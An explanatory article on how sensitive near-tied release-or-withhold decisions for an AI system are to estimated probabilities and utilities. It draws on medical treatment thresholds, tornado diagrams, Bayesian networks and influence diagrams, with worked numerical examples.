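# Sensitivity of near-tied expected-value decisions to estimated probabilities and utilities at safety thresholds

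## What a near-tied release decision is

A company that has trained an AI system must decide whether to release it or hold it back, and the two options can have almost equal expected value. A small change in the estimated probability or severity of a serious incident is then enough to reverse the choice. Decision analysis, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, has methods for such near ties, which medical researchers have developed since the 1970s for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is in doubt. The methods matter for AI because, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), companies necessarily accept some risk when they deploy a model, while estimates of that risk are still highly unreliable.

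Suppose that withholding a system is worth 0, and that releasing it is worth +10 if no serious incident follows and −990 if one does. The best estimate of the probability of an incident is 0.9%. These four numbers form the base case, the set of best estimates from which a sensitivity analysis starts.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For release that gives

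0.991 × 10 + 0.009 × (−990) = 9.91 − 8.91 = +1.00

Withholding has an expected value of 0, so release is better by 1.00. Now put the probability of an incident at 1.1% and leave everything else alone:

0.989 × 10 + 0.011 × (−990) = 9.89 − 10.89 = −1.00

Withholding is now better by the same amount, though only the probability estimate has changed, by a fifth of a percentage point. The value gap is the expected value of one option minus that of its best alternative. Here it equals 10 − 1000p, where p is the probability of an incident, so each additional tenth of a percentage point lowers the gap by one unit, and the gap is zero at p = 1%. That 1% is the break-even value of the probability, where the two options have equal expected value. The stakes also have break-even values.

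The 0.9% is the probability of an incident given release, in line with the standard definition of expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. It is most naturally read as a degree of belief, since nobody can release the same system a thousand times and count the incidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that probabilities in an expected-value calculation may be objective chances, personal degrees of belief or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants.

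### Why a gap of 1 means nothing by itself

The values +10, 0 and −990 are utilities, not dollar amounts. A utility measures how good or bad an outcome is, on a scale whose zero and unit the analyst may choose freely. One reason to distinguish utility from money is that an extra ducat is worth less to a rich man than to a pauper, as Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738.

Ranking the outcomes is not enough to decide between options. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a walker who must choose whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With utilities of 10 for walking dry and unencumbered, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The umbrella is worth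 carrying above a 50% chance of rain with the first utilities and above 67% with the second, and the 60% forecast lies between these break-even values.

Utilities have to show how far apart outcomes are as well as their order, and these distances are usually worked out from preferences over gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must therefore be three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. It is 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

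The same reading applies to the release decision. Withholding, at 0, sits 99% of the way up from the incident at −990 to the safe release at +10. Anyone who accepts those three utilities is therefore committed to being indifferent between withholding the system and releasing it with a 1% chance of an incident. Because this break-even probability expresses the same judgement about the stakes as the utilities, an analyst can check the utilities by asking the people who supplied them for the highest probability of an incident at which they would still release. If they answer 3%, either the −990 or the +10 does not reflect their view.

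The utilities also reflect the preferences of a particular person or organization, and without further assumptions they can't be compared between people. A company and a regulator can agree on the estimate of 0.9% and still disagree about release because their utilities differ, even if neither has made an error in arithmetic or in assessing the evidence.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so replacing every utility u with a·u + b, where a is positive, doesn't change which option is better. It does multiply the gap between their expected values by a. In the release decision the gap is 1, and multiplying every value by 100 makes it 100. If the incident is set at 0 and the safe release at 1, withholding has a value of 0.99, release has an expected value of 0.991, and the gap is 0.001. All these scales express the same preferences, so the size of the gap alone doesn't show that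 the decision is close.

Fixing the scale does not help much either. Suppose releasing a different system is worth +2 if all goes well and −2 if an incident follows, and the chance of an incident is 25%. The expected value of release is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.00, the same gap as in the first decision. But here the probability of an incident would have to double, to 50%, before withholding became the better choice.

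The amount an input must change to reverse the choice stays the same under every change of scale. In the base case, the probability must rise from 0.9% to 1.0%, which is an increase of 0.1 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.11. For rare events the factor is usually more informative, because a rise of 0.1 points barely changes an estimate of 50% but triples an estimate of 0.05%.

A decision is near-tied when the value gap changes sign both close to the base case and within the range of estimates that the evidence leaves open. If unusually good evidence confined the probability to between 0.88% and 0.92%, the decision would not be near-tied, however small the gap. For AI, there is little data from past incidents and estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement, so they could easily be off by a factor of 1.11.

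### Two things called a threshold

Decision analysts often call the break-even value a threshold. People who write about AI safety usually use the word to mean something else. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both can be a probability of harm, with release on one side and withholding on the other.

The break-even probability is calculated from the stakes, so it changes when they do. If a safe release were worth +20 instead of +10, it would rise from 1% to 20/1010, or about 2%, because more benefit justifies more risk. A safety limit, by contrast, is a fixed maximum of accepted risk that a company or regulator sets in advance. Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds and define them by the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in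 a billion per flight-hour. One reason they give for setting the limit beforehand is that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate.

The safety limit and the break-even value can disagree in either direction. Under a safety limit of 0.5%, the company cannot release the system at an estimated risk of 0.9%, although release has the higher expected value. Under a limit of 2%, it may release the system at 1.1%, although withholding it has the higher expected value. Whoever sets the limit can take benefits into account, and Koessler and colleagues note that larger benefits can justify a less strict limit. But the limit stays fixed until someone revises it, while the break-even value changes with every new estimate of the system's benefits. A risk described as "just under the threshold" could therefore be just under the break-even value, in which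 case the choice makes little difference to expected value, or just under a safety limit, in which case release is permitted but the difference in expected value could be large.

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI capability, such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards or stops a release. It stands in for a safety limit because a model's capabilities are easier to measure than the risk it poses.

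### The treatment threshold of 1975

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the break-even probability to medicine in "Therapeutic decision making: A cost-benefit analysis", published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. They considered a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient is ill. According to Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, the model assumes that the patient either has one particular illness or does not, and that an effective treatment exists. It also assumes that a patient with the illness loses a finite benefit if untreated, and that a patient without it suffers a finite harm, such as the risk of complications, if treated.

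Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the model with four utilities: U1 for treating a patient who has the disease, U2 for treating one who does not, U3 for leaving a diseased patient untreated and U4 for leaving a healthy one untreated. The benefit of treatment is B = U1 − U3, what a diseased patient gains from it. The harm is H = U4 − U2, what a healthy patient loses. If p is the probability of disease, the two options are equal when

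p·U1 + (1 − p)·U2 = p·U3 + (1 − p)·U4

Collecting terms gives p·B = (1 − p)·H. At the break-even point, in other words, the benefit weighted by the chance of disease equals the harm weighted by the chance of health. Solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

p = 1/(1 + B/H)

The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above the threshold, but not if it is below. The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, so the units of utility cancel out.

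The lecture slides *Treatment Thresholds & Value of Information* work through the use of anticoagulants for a patient who may have another pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. On a scale where the best outcome is 1, treatment is worth 0.990 with an embolism and 0.992 without, while no treatment is worth 0.750 with an embolism and 1.000 without. The benefit of treatment is 0.240, the harm is 0.008 and their ratio is 30, so the threshold probability for treating is 1/31, or 3.2%. A doctor who cannot say whether the probability is 10% or 40% can still act, because both are well above the threshold. For this reason, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, describe the threshold as the link between graded evidence and a yes-or-no decision. According to Gouvernet and colleagues, Pauker and Kassirer held that the model is usable even where nobody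 can validate the benefits, costs and probabilities exactly, and their paper already included a sensitivity analysis of all three. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they added two further thresholds for a doctor who can also test first.

Applying the formula to AI swaps the roles of acting and not acting. Treatment protects against the disease, and withholding the system protects against an incident, so withholding corresponds to treatment and release to leaving the patient untreated. The "disease" is the state in which the system would cause a serious incident if the company released it.

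| Term | In medicine | In the release decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | Treat, disease present | Withhold an unsafe system | 0 |
| U2 | Treat, disease absent | Withhold a safe system | 0 |
| U3 | Do not treat, disease present | Release an unsafe system | −990 |
| U4 | Do not treat, disease absent | Release a safe system | +10 |
| B = U1 − U3 | Benefit of treating the ill | Loss avoided by withholding an unsafe system | 990 |
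| H = U4 − U2 | Harm of treating the healthy | Gain forgone by withholding a safe system | 10 |

The ratio B/H is 99, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, which is where the gap changed sign above. In a release decision, B/H is the loss ratio, meaning the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from withholding a safe one. The company should withhold the system if the probability that it is unsafe is above 1%, and release it if the probability is lower.

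A reader who skips the swap and enters the benefit of release as B = 10 and its harm as H = 990 gets 1/(1 + 10/990), or 99%. This is also correct, but it is the probability of *safety* above which release is the better choice. A reader who mistook it for the threshold on the probability of an incident would release at any incident probability below 99%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same thing in both the probability and the utility. In medicine, this happens when the definition of the disease already includes the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a recurrent clot. In the release decision, the −990 has to be the value of an incident that has actually happened. If someone arrived at it by averaging over the chance that nothing goes wrong, multiplying by 0.9% would discount the harm twice.

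Thresholds this low have drawn an objection within medicine. For suspected tuberculosis, Djulbegovic and colleagues report an estimated benefit-to-harm ratio of about 36, which gives a treatment threshold of about 2.7%. They consider treatment at that probability hardly rational, because most of the people treated do not have tuberculosis and the result would be overtreatment and waste. When the researchers who made the estimate accounted for how doctors feel about their own mistakes, the threshold rose to between 20% and 60%.

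The release decision is open to the opposite complaint, that a low break-even value leads to too little action instead of too much. Of a hundred systems withheld at exactly 1%, about ninety-nine would have done no harm. Withholding those ninety-nine forgoes 99 × 10 = 990, and withholding the unsafe one avoids a loss of 990, so the number of mistakes is a poor guide when their sizes differ this much. Someone who still finds 1% absurdly strict probably disagrees with the utilities, perhaps because the +10 leaves out part of what people lose when a useful system is withheld. Or they may reject expected value as the standard for such choices, in which case no change to the numbers will satisfy them.

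## Finding the value at which the choice reverses

The treatment threshold is the break-even value of a probability, but the benefit and the loss in a release decision can be wrong too, and each has its own break-even value. Let p be the probability of an incident, B the benefit of a safe release compared with withholding, and L the loss from an incident compared with withholding. In the base case p is 0.9%, B is 10 and L is 990. (The letters differ from the medical formula, where B stood for the benefit of treating. Here B is the benefit of releasing.) The value gap is

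gap = (1 − p)B − pL

To find a break-even value, set the gap to zero and solve for one input while the other two stay at the base case:

p* = B/(B + L) = 10/1000 = 1.0%

L* = (1 − p)B/p = 9.91/0.009 = 1,101

B* = pL/(1 − p) = 8.91/0.991 = 8.99

So the choice reverses if the probability rises by 11.1%, if the loss rises by 11.2%, or if the benefit falls by 10.1%.

These three percentages are close together because all three inputs enter the same comparison. Rearranging the formula shows that release is better as long as the odds of an incident, p/(1 − p), are below B/L. In the base case the odds are 0.00908 and B/L is 0.01010, which is 1.112 times as large. Multiplying either the odds or L by 1.112, or dividing B by 1.112, makes the two sides equal. With two outcomes and two options, a decision that is close in one input is therefore about equally close in the others, at least for rare incidents,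 and the inputs differ instead in how well the analyst knows each of them.

The analyst should vary the differences B and L, not the utilities themselves, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. Withholding has a utility of 0 here, so increasing it by 25% leaves it at 0.

### Varying one input at a time

A one-way sensitivity analysis recalculates the gap in expected value as one input varies and the others stay fixed. In the analysis below, the probability varies from a third of its estimate to three times it, and the benefit and loss each vary over a factor of about two. The analysis does not show whether evidence supports these ranges.

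| Input | Base case | Break-even value | Change needed | Range | Gap at low end | Gap at high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.9% | 1.0% | +11.1% | 0.3% to 2.7% | +7.00 | −17.00 |
| Loss L | 990 | 1,101 | +11.2% | 500 to 2,000 | +5.41 | −8.09 |
| Benefit B | 10 | 8.99 | −10.1% | 5 to 20 | −3.96 | +10.91 |

*Primer on Medical Decision Analysis* (Krahn, Naglie and colleagues, 1997) calls a result sensitive to an input if the break-even value lies within the input's plausible range. By that test, this decision is sensitive to all three inputs.

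The same information fits on a graph, with the input on the horizontal axis and a line for the expected value of each option. Withholding is a flat line at 0, and release falls from +10 when p, the probability of an incident, is 0 to −990 when p is 1. The lines cross at 1%. TreeAge's *31.8 Single Outcome Sensitivity Analysis*, part of the manual for a commercial decision-tree program, gives a tutorial example in which an investor chooses between a risky investment and a certificate of deposit paying 5%. The lines cross where the probability of an extreme outcome is 0.17. Since the best estimates are 0.25 and 0.3, the manual suggests that the choice may not be sensitive to this probability. But 0.25 is only about one and a half times 0.17, and an error of that size would not be unusual for many estimates of rare events.

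Krahn and colleagues recommend first varying each input over its whole possible range, including implausible extremes, because this reveals mistakes in the model. In their example, a doctor who suspects giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries, can treat every patient with the steroid prednisone, treat none, or take a biopsy first. In an early version of their model, the biopsy option lost value as fast as treating everyone when complications of prednisone became more likely. It should have lost value more slowly, because only 40% of the patients in the biopsy option received the drug. The model had mistakenly applied the complications to patients with negative biopsies, who never took prednisone. An error like this also moves the break-even values, so it helps to check the slopes before solving for those values. In the release decision, a graph in which the value of withholding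 changed with p would indicate an error.

### Tornado diagrams

A tornado diagram puts several one-way analyses on one chart. The York Health Economics Consortium (YHEC) glossary entry *Tornado diagram* (2016) describes a horizontal bar for each input. The bar shows how far the result moves as that input goes from one plausible extreme to the other. The bars are ordered from widest at the top to narrowest at the bottom, which produces the funnel shape.

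For the release decision, the bar for the probability runs from −17.00 to +7.00, a width of 24 units. The bars for the benefit and the loss are 14.87 and 13.50 units wide. A vertical line at a gap of zero marks where the choice reverses, and all three bars cross it. *Economic evaluation of the Liverpool heart failure virtual ward model* includes such a line for a remote care programme. Its four bars, each for a change of 15% either way, all stay on the side where the programme saves money.

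The width of a bar is the slope of the gap multiplied by the length of the range the analyst chose, so the top bar is not necessarily the most important input. If every input varies by 25% either way, the widths become 4.96 for the benefit, 4.50 for the probability and 4.46 for the loss. The probability no longer ranks first, and the three are nearly equal. If every input varies by only 10% either way, the same near-tied decision looks robust because no bar crosses zero, although the bar for the benefit comes within 0.009 of it.

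Uniform percentages like these are common. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of adebrelimab in combination with chemotherapy for first-line treatment*, a study of a lung-cancer drug, varies its inputs by 25% because 10% might understate the uncertainty and 50% might overstate it, and cites similar studies that use 20% to 25%. A uniform percentage makes studies easier to compare, but it assigns the same uncertainty to a well-measured price and a guessed probability. Oracle's *Specifying Tornado Chart Options* describes software that by default instead takes the ends of each bar from percentiles of the input's probability distribution. The bars then reflect someone's beliefs about each input, and can mislead if those beliefs are wrong.

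The range of values tested matters much less when the options are far apart. In *Cost-effectiveness of capivasertib plus abiraterone for PTEN-deficient metastatic hormone-sensitive prostate cancer*, the net benefit of adding a drug, with health gains converted into dollars, stays below about −$800,000 for every value tested, including a 30% price cut.

If the bars show the value of whichever option is best, instead of the gap between two named options, they hide part of the effect. At an incident probability of 2.7%, release is worth −17 and withholding 0, so the bar ends at 0 and does not show how bad release has become. For this reason, TreeAge's *31.4 Tornado diagrams outputs for CE models* cautions that the width of a bar is not particularly relevant when the best option may have changed within the range.

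A tornado diagram also leaves out everything between the two ends of a range. Borgonovo, Baucells and colleagues (2025), in *Direction of impact for explainable risk assessment modeling*, say this hides an assumption that the result only rises or only falls as the input increases. They demonstrate the problem with the Ishigami function, a standard test case built from sine waves. With one natural choice of ranges, the function has the same value at both ends of every range as at the base case, so the diagram is empty even though the function depends on all three of its inputs. With slightly narrower ranges, bars appear for two of the inputs. The third has no bar because the base value of another input cancels its effect, which would appear only if both inputs were changed together.

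Plotting the whole curve for each input shows where it rises and falls. A spiderplot shows several of these curves on the same axes, all passing through the base case. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends using both charts, since a tornado diagram can summarize many inputs while a spiderplot gives more detail on a few.

### Three or more outcomes

With two outcomes, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other by the same amount, but with three, the analyst has to decide which of the other two probabilities to lower. The break-even value can depend heavily on that decision.

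Suppose the company finds that one in ten releases without a serious incident would involve a minor one. A smooth release is worth +12 and a minor incident −8, so releases without a serious incident still average +10. The probabilities are 89.19% for a smooth release, 9.91% for a minor incident and 0.90% for a serious one, and the gap is still 1.00. How likely would minor incidents have to be before withholding became the better choice?

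| Rule for the other probabilities | Break-even probability of a minor incident | Probability of a serious incident at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth releases and serious incidents keep their ratio to each other | 19.9% | 0.80% |
| Only smooth releases change | 14.9% | 0.90% |
| Serious incidents keep their ratio to minor ones | 10.8% | 0.98% |
| Only serious incidents change | 9.8% | 1.00% |

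Minor incidents would have to double under the first rule to make release the worse choice, while a rise of about 9% is enough under the third. In the last row, each additional minor incident replaces a serious one, so release becomes the worse choice if minor incidents fall instead.

The first rule is called proportional covariation. If the input moves from θ to θ′, the rule multiplies each of the other probabilities by (1 − θ′)/(1 − θ), so they keep their ratios to one another and the total remains 1. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, call it the gold standard because of its theoretical properties. It is a sensible default when nobody knows anything about how the outcomes are related. In this example, however, it implies that serious incidents become rarer as minor ones become more common. A safety team that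 regards minor incidents as warnings of serious ones would expect the opposite, and should use the third rule.

*Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015) compares the proportional rule with two others. The uniform rule divides the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes, which here would give a serious incident a probability of 45%. The order-preserving rule keeps the outcomes in the same order of likelihood, but it limits how far the input can move.

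The structure of a decision tree often determines which rule applies, without anyone noticing. Krahn and colleagues advise giving every chance node only two branches, so that each probability can vary from 0 to 1. If the first node separates serious incidents from everything else and the second separates minor incidents from smooth releases, changing the second probability produces the second row of the table. If the first node separates any incident from none and the second separates serious incidents from minor ones, changing the first probability produces the third row. Both trees give the same expected value in the base case, so the analyst has to state which rule was used because readers cannot infer it from that value.

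The break-even probability of a serious incident hardly depends on which outcomes the extra probability is taken from, because so little has to move. It stays within 0.002 percentage points of 1.0% whether the extra probability comes from smooth releases, minor incidents or both in proportion.

### Three or more options

A company can also do something between releasing a system to everyone and withholding it. Suppose it could give access only to vetted users, which would be worth +1.5 without an incident and would carry a tenth of the incident probability of a full release. The loss from an incident is the same. The expected value of vetted access is then

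1.5 × (1 − p/10) − 990 × p/10 = 1.5 − 99.15p

At the base case, vetted access has an expected value of 0.61. Full release is still the best option at 1.00, but its lead over the next-best option has shrunk from 1.00 to 0.39. Full release and vetted access have equal expected values at p = 0.94%, and vetted access and withholding do at p = 1.51%. Vetted access is the best option between these two values.

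Full release and withholding still have equal expected value at the old break-even value of 1.0%, but the best option no longer changes there, because vetted access is better than both, with an expected value of 0.51. A threshold analysis therefore has to state which option becomes best as well as the value at which the change occurs. Otherwise, "sensitive to the probability of an incident" could mean that a slightly higher estimate makes it best to vet users or that it makes it best to abandon the release.

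Software can misidentify these thresholds if it checks too few points. TreeAge's *31.9 Threshold analysis* describes a case in which option A is best at one end of an interval, B in the middle and C at the other end. The program checks only the ends, so it reports a single switch from A to C, which does not exist. The release decision has the same pattern, with full release best at p = 0.3%, vetted access best between 0.94% and 1.51%, and withholding best at p = 2.7%. A straight line between the values at 0.3% and 2.7% puts the switch from full release to withholding at 1.0% and misses vetted access.

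### More than one break-even value

In a simple tree, the gap between the options' expected values changes linearly with any single probability. Each path's probability is a product of branch probabilities, and if a given probability appears at most once in each product, changing it changes the expected value at a constant rate. Unless the gap is constant, it therefore crosses zero at most once.

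The line bends when an input enters the calculation more than once. Suppose the +10 consists of a benefit of 12 that grows in proportion to the number of users and a fixed support cost of 2. Suppose also that an incident takes two users who combine what each has obtained from the system, so its probability grows with the square of the number of users. If a is the number of users as a multiple of the forecast, the gap is

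(1 − 0.009a²)(12a − 2) − 0.009a² × 990

At a = 1 this is 1.00, as before, but it falls to zero at a = 0.19 and a = 1.14. With fewer than 19% of the forecast users, the system doesn't earn back its support cost, and with over 14% more users than forecast, the risk outweighs the benefit.

A coarse grid can miss both break-even values. A program that checked only a tenth of the forecast and one and a half times the forecast would find withholding better at both points, with gaps of −0.89 and −4.37, and report neither value. TreeAge notes that adding intervals never removes this problem entirely, since two switches can always fall inside one interval. Interpolation introduces a smaller error. A straight line between a = 1 and a = 1.5 crosses zero at 1.09, while the true value is 1.14. Interpolation is exact when the gap changes linearly, and otherwise its error shrinks as the intervals get narrower.

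TreeAge's dedicated threshold search subdivides the range until it has located the value to within a tolerance that the user sets. The tolerance is in the units of the input, so it is easy to set too large for rare events. If the break-even probability is 1%, a tolerance of 0.01 allows any value from 0% to 2%. Where the model has a formula, as here, it is safer to plot it and solve it directly.

### Bounds in Bayesian networks

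The probability of an incident may come from a larger model, such as a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain variables in which arrows show direct dependence. Each variable has a table of probabilities conditional on the variables that point to it. Given evidence, the network yields an updated probability for the variable of interest. The analyst then wants to know how far a table entry can move before the decision changes.

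Suppose the 0.9% came from a network with only two variables, whether the system is unsafe and whether it passes a safety test. Before the test, the probability that it is unsafe is 5%. An unsafe system passes 15% of the time and a safe one 87% of the time. This system has passed. Let θ be the probability that an unsafe system passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is unsafe given that it passed is

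0.05θ/(0.05θ + 0.95 × 0.87) = 0.05θ/(0.05θ + 0.8265)

which is 0.90% at θ = 15%. Setting the expression equal to the 1% break-even probability gives θ = 16.7%. The company should release the system if its test misses fewer than 16.7% of unsafe systems, and withhold it if the test misses more. The other two entries have bounds as well. Withholding becomes better if the initial probability is above 5.5% instead of 5%, or if safe systems pass less than 78% of the time instead of 87%.

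The same procedure works in large networks. As Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli explain, the output under proportional covariation is always a ratio of two linear functions of any single entry:

f(θ) = (c₀ + c₁θ)/(d₀ + d₁θ)

The probability of the outcome given the evidence, f(θ), is the joint probability of the outcome and the evidence divided by the probability of the evidence. The numerator and denominator are each linear in θ, so f(θ) has four constants. The software finds these constants, and the analyst solves f(θ) = p* for θ. *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) gives the slope of such a function as a constant divided by the square of the denominator. The slope therefore never changes sign, so the function can cross a given threshold at most once.

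That guarantee fails for dynamic networks, which repeat the same variables at each time step. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks*, Charitos and van der Gaag (2012) studied one for diagnosing pneumonia in intensive-care patients on ventilators, with 30 variables for each day. An entry such as the probability of a symptom given pneumonia appears once for every day, so the output is a ratio of polynomials whose degree grows with the number of days. The output can therefore rise and fall several times as the entry varies.

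Charitos and van der Gaag combined the pneumonia network with the decision model that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980, in which a doctor withholds treatment at low probabilities of disease, gathers more information at intermediate ones and treats at high ones. For one patient on the fourth day, the probability of pneumonia was 13.4%, and the doctor would gather more information at any probability between 12% and 64%. The network included an estimate of 0.7 for the probability that a patient with pneumonia has leucocytosis, a raised count of white blood cells. The patient's probability of pneumonia would be 12% if this estimate were 0.676, and 64% if it were 1.106, which is impossible for a probability. The decision therefore stays the same for any value above 0.676. Charitos and van der Gaag conclude that the decision is not very robust, since lowering the estimate by about 3% would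 change it.

Charitos and van der Gaag's second example, which has several break-even values, varies the probability of a low temperature in patients without pneumonia who are taking certain drugs. The estimate is 0.2. With thresholds of 34% and 88%, the doctor should withhold treatment if this probability is between 0.092 and 0.434, gather more information if it is below 0.092 or between 0.434 and 0.878, and treat at once if it is above 0.878. An analyst who searched only upward from 0.2 would miss the closer break-even value at 0.092. Charitos and van der Gaag still describe the decision as relatively robust, because the probability would have to fall by more than half or more than double to change it.

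### Bounds in influence diagrams

An influence diagram adds decisions and utilities to a Bayesian network, so the analyst can look for changes in the best option without first working out a threshold probability. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, use the term "admissible interval" for the range of one input over which the best strategy remains best, with all other inputs fixed.

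With a single decision, the expected utility of each option is a straight line in the input. A rival whose line has a higher slope catches up after an increase equal to the current lead divided by the difference in slopes. In the release decision with vetted access, full release leads withholding by 1.00 and its slope is lower by 1000, so withholding catches up after a rise of 0.100 percentage points. Full release leads vetted access by only 0.39, and the difference in slopes is 901, so vetted access catches up after 0.044 points. The smallest such increase sets the upper end of the interval, here 0.94%. Rivals with lower slopes set the lower end in the same way. Full release has none, so its interval runs from 0% to 0.94%. (The theorem as Bhattacharjya and Shachter print it has the upward and downward changes the wrong way round in the formula for the interval.)

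A sequence of decisions is harder to handle, because changing an input can alter what the person would do later. In one example, someone can pay for a weather report before deciding whether to take an umbrella. At a 60% chance of sun, the best strategy is to buy the report and take the umbrella only if it forecasts rain. This stays the best strategy as long as the chance of sun is between 44% and 84%. Outside that range the report isn't worth its price, and the person does better to take the umbrella if the chance of sun is below 44% and leave it if the chance is above 84%.

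Their algorithm finds bounds for every input at once, but the bounds may not be exact. For the chance of sun, the strategy is certain to remain best between 44% and 67%, and certain not to be best outside 44% to 89%. The result is uncertain between 67% and 89% because, above 67%, she would make a different choice about the umbrella if she had not bought the report. The current strategy never reaches that choice, but the change makes going without the report more attractive, and the algorithm doesn't check whether that makes it the better option.

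Bhattacharjya and Shachter recommend finding the exact bound by binary search. The analyst re-solves the whole problem at the midpoint of an interval that contains the bound, keeps the half in which the best strategy changes, and repeats. About ten rounds locate a bound to within a thousandth. They suggest first using the fast algorithm to identify the inputs that might matter, then running the search only on those.

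All of this work distinguishes between keeping the original strategy and choosing again for each new value. *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012) calls the first approach open loop analysis and the second closed loop analysis. Open loop analysis requires less computation and shows how a plan would perform if the company were already committed to it. To find where the choice reverses, however, the analyst has to compare the plan with its alternatives at each value.

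An example from the same work varies the decision maker's attitude to risk while keeping the probabilities and sums of money fixed. The owner of an oil field can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill. An owner indifferent to risk should drill without testing. A moderately risk-averse owner should test, and drill only if the result is positive. An even more cautious owner should neither test nor drill. In the release decision, the utilities +10, 0 and −990 already reflect attitude to risk, so a more cautious company would have a higher L relative to B and a break-even probability below 1%.

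## Changing several estimates together

In the base case, withholding becomes the better choice if the probability of an incident rises by 11.1%, or if the loss rises by 11.2%, provided the other estimates are exactly right. Suppose instead that both estimates are 6% too low, so that p is really 0.954% and L is really 1,049.4. With the benefit still at 10, the gap is

10 − 0.00954 × (10 + 1,049.4) = 10 − 10.11 = −0.11

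Withholding is now better, although neither input has moved much more than halfway to its own break-even value. An error of about 5.4% in each input is enough to reverse the choice. If the benefit is also overestimated, an error of 3.6% in each of the three inputs is enough.

In the earlier tornado diagram, which varies each estimate by 10% on its own, no bar crosses zero. But when p and L are both 10% higher, the gap is −0.88.

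### Two inputs on one graph

A two-way analysis puts p on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis, so that each point is one pair of estimates. Release and withholding have equal expected value wherever

p(10 + L) = 10

This boundary is a curve that falls from a probability of 1.96% at a loss of 500 to 0.50% at a loss of 2,000. Release is better below the curve, and withholding is better above it.

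The base case lies a little below the curve. A horizontal line through it meets the curve at p = 1.0%, and a vertical line meets it at L = 1,101, which are the two one-way break-even values. One-way analysis looks only along these two lines. If p and L can each vary by 10%, the possible pairs fill a rectangle around the base case, and about a tenth of its area lies beyond the curve, in the corner where both are high. Neither line reaches that corner. (A tenth of the area is a tenth of the probability only if all the pairs in the rectangle are equally likely.)

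The graph also shows which errors cancel. If p is 6% higher than estimated and L is 6% lower, the gap is 1.03, almost the same as before. So two experts who disagree about both numbers may still agree about the release if the one with the higher probability estimate has the lower loss estimate.

Software draws the graph by finding the best option at each point of a grid and colouring each option's region. TreeAge's *2-way sensitivity analysis thresholds* gives the example of a company in a dispute over a delivery of coal. Going to court is better for most pairs of probabilities, and settling is better only when the jury is likely to find both that the coal was below specification and that it damaged the equipment. A third option adds a third region. When vetted access is available, as in the previous section, errors of only 2.4% in both p and L make it better than full release.

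A third uncertain input needs a separate graph for each of its values, and a fourth makes the method impractical.

### Estimates built from a chain

The probability of an incident is often itself a product. Suppose the company arrived at 0.9% by multiplying five estimates, each conditional on the stages before it:

- someone makes a serious attempt to misuse the system (50%)
- they get past its safeguards (30%)
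- the system gives them usable help (40%)
- they act on it (30%)
- the act causes a serious incident (50%)

The product is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.009. Published models of harm from AI often have this form.

Any one of these estimates would have to be 11.1% too low to reverse the choice by itself. If all five are too low, an error of about 2.1% in each is enough (the fifth root of 1.111, minus one). At 2.2%, the product is 1.003% and withholding is better. The second estimate, the chance of getting past safeguards, would then be 30.7% instead of 30%, and nobody can measure it that precisely. With ten stages, an error of 1.1% in each would be enough.

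Errors in the estimates add up to more when they have a common cause. Suppose the evidence leaves each of the five stages uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5, because the spread on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of stages. If one mistaken assumption pushes all five estimates the same way, the factor is 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. For example, a company that overrates its test team could underestimate several stages at once.

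A common cause of error can also change the expected product of the estimates, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose the five true values are equally likely to be all 20% above their estimates or all 20% below. Their product is then either 2.49 or 0.33 times the original estimate, for an average of 1.41 times. This raises the expected probability of an incident from 0.9% to 1.27%, and the gap becomes −2.67. If the five errors were independent, the expected probability would stay at 0.9%.

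### Inputs that rise and fall together

The probability and the loss can be linked in the same way. A more capable system may be both more likely to cause an incident and likely to cause a worse one. Suppose the company does not know how capable its system is, and gives equal chances to two cases:

| Case | Probability p | Loss L | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 0.5% | 500 | +7.45 |
| More capable | 1.3% | 1,480 | −9.37 |
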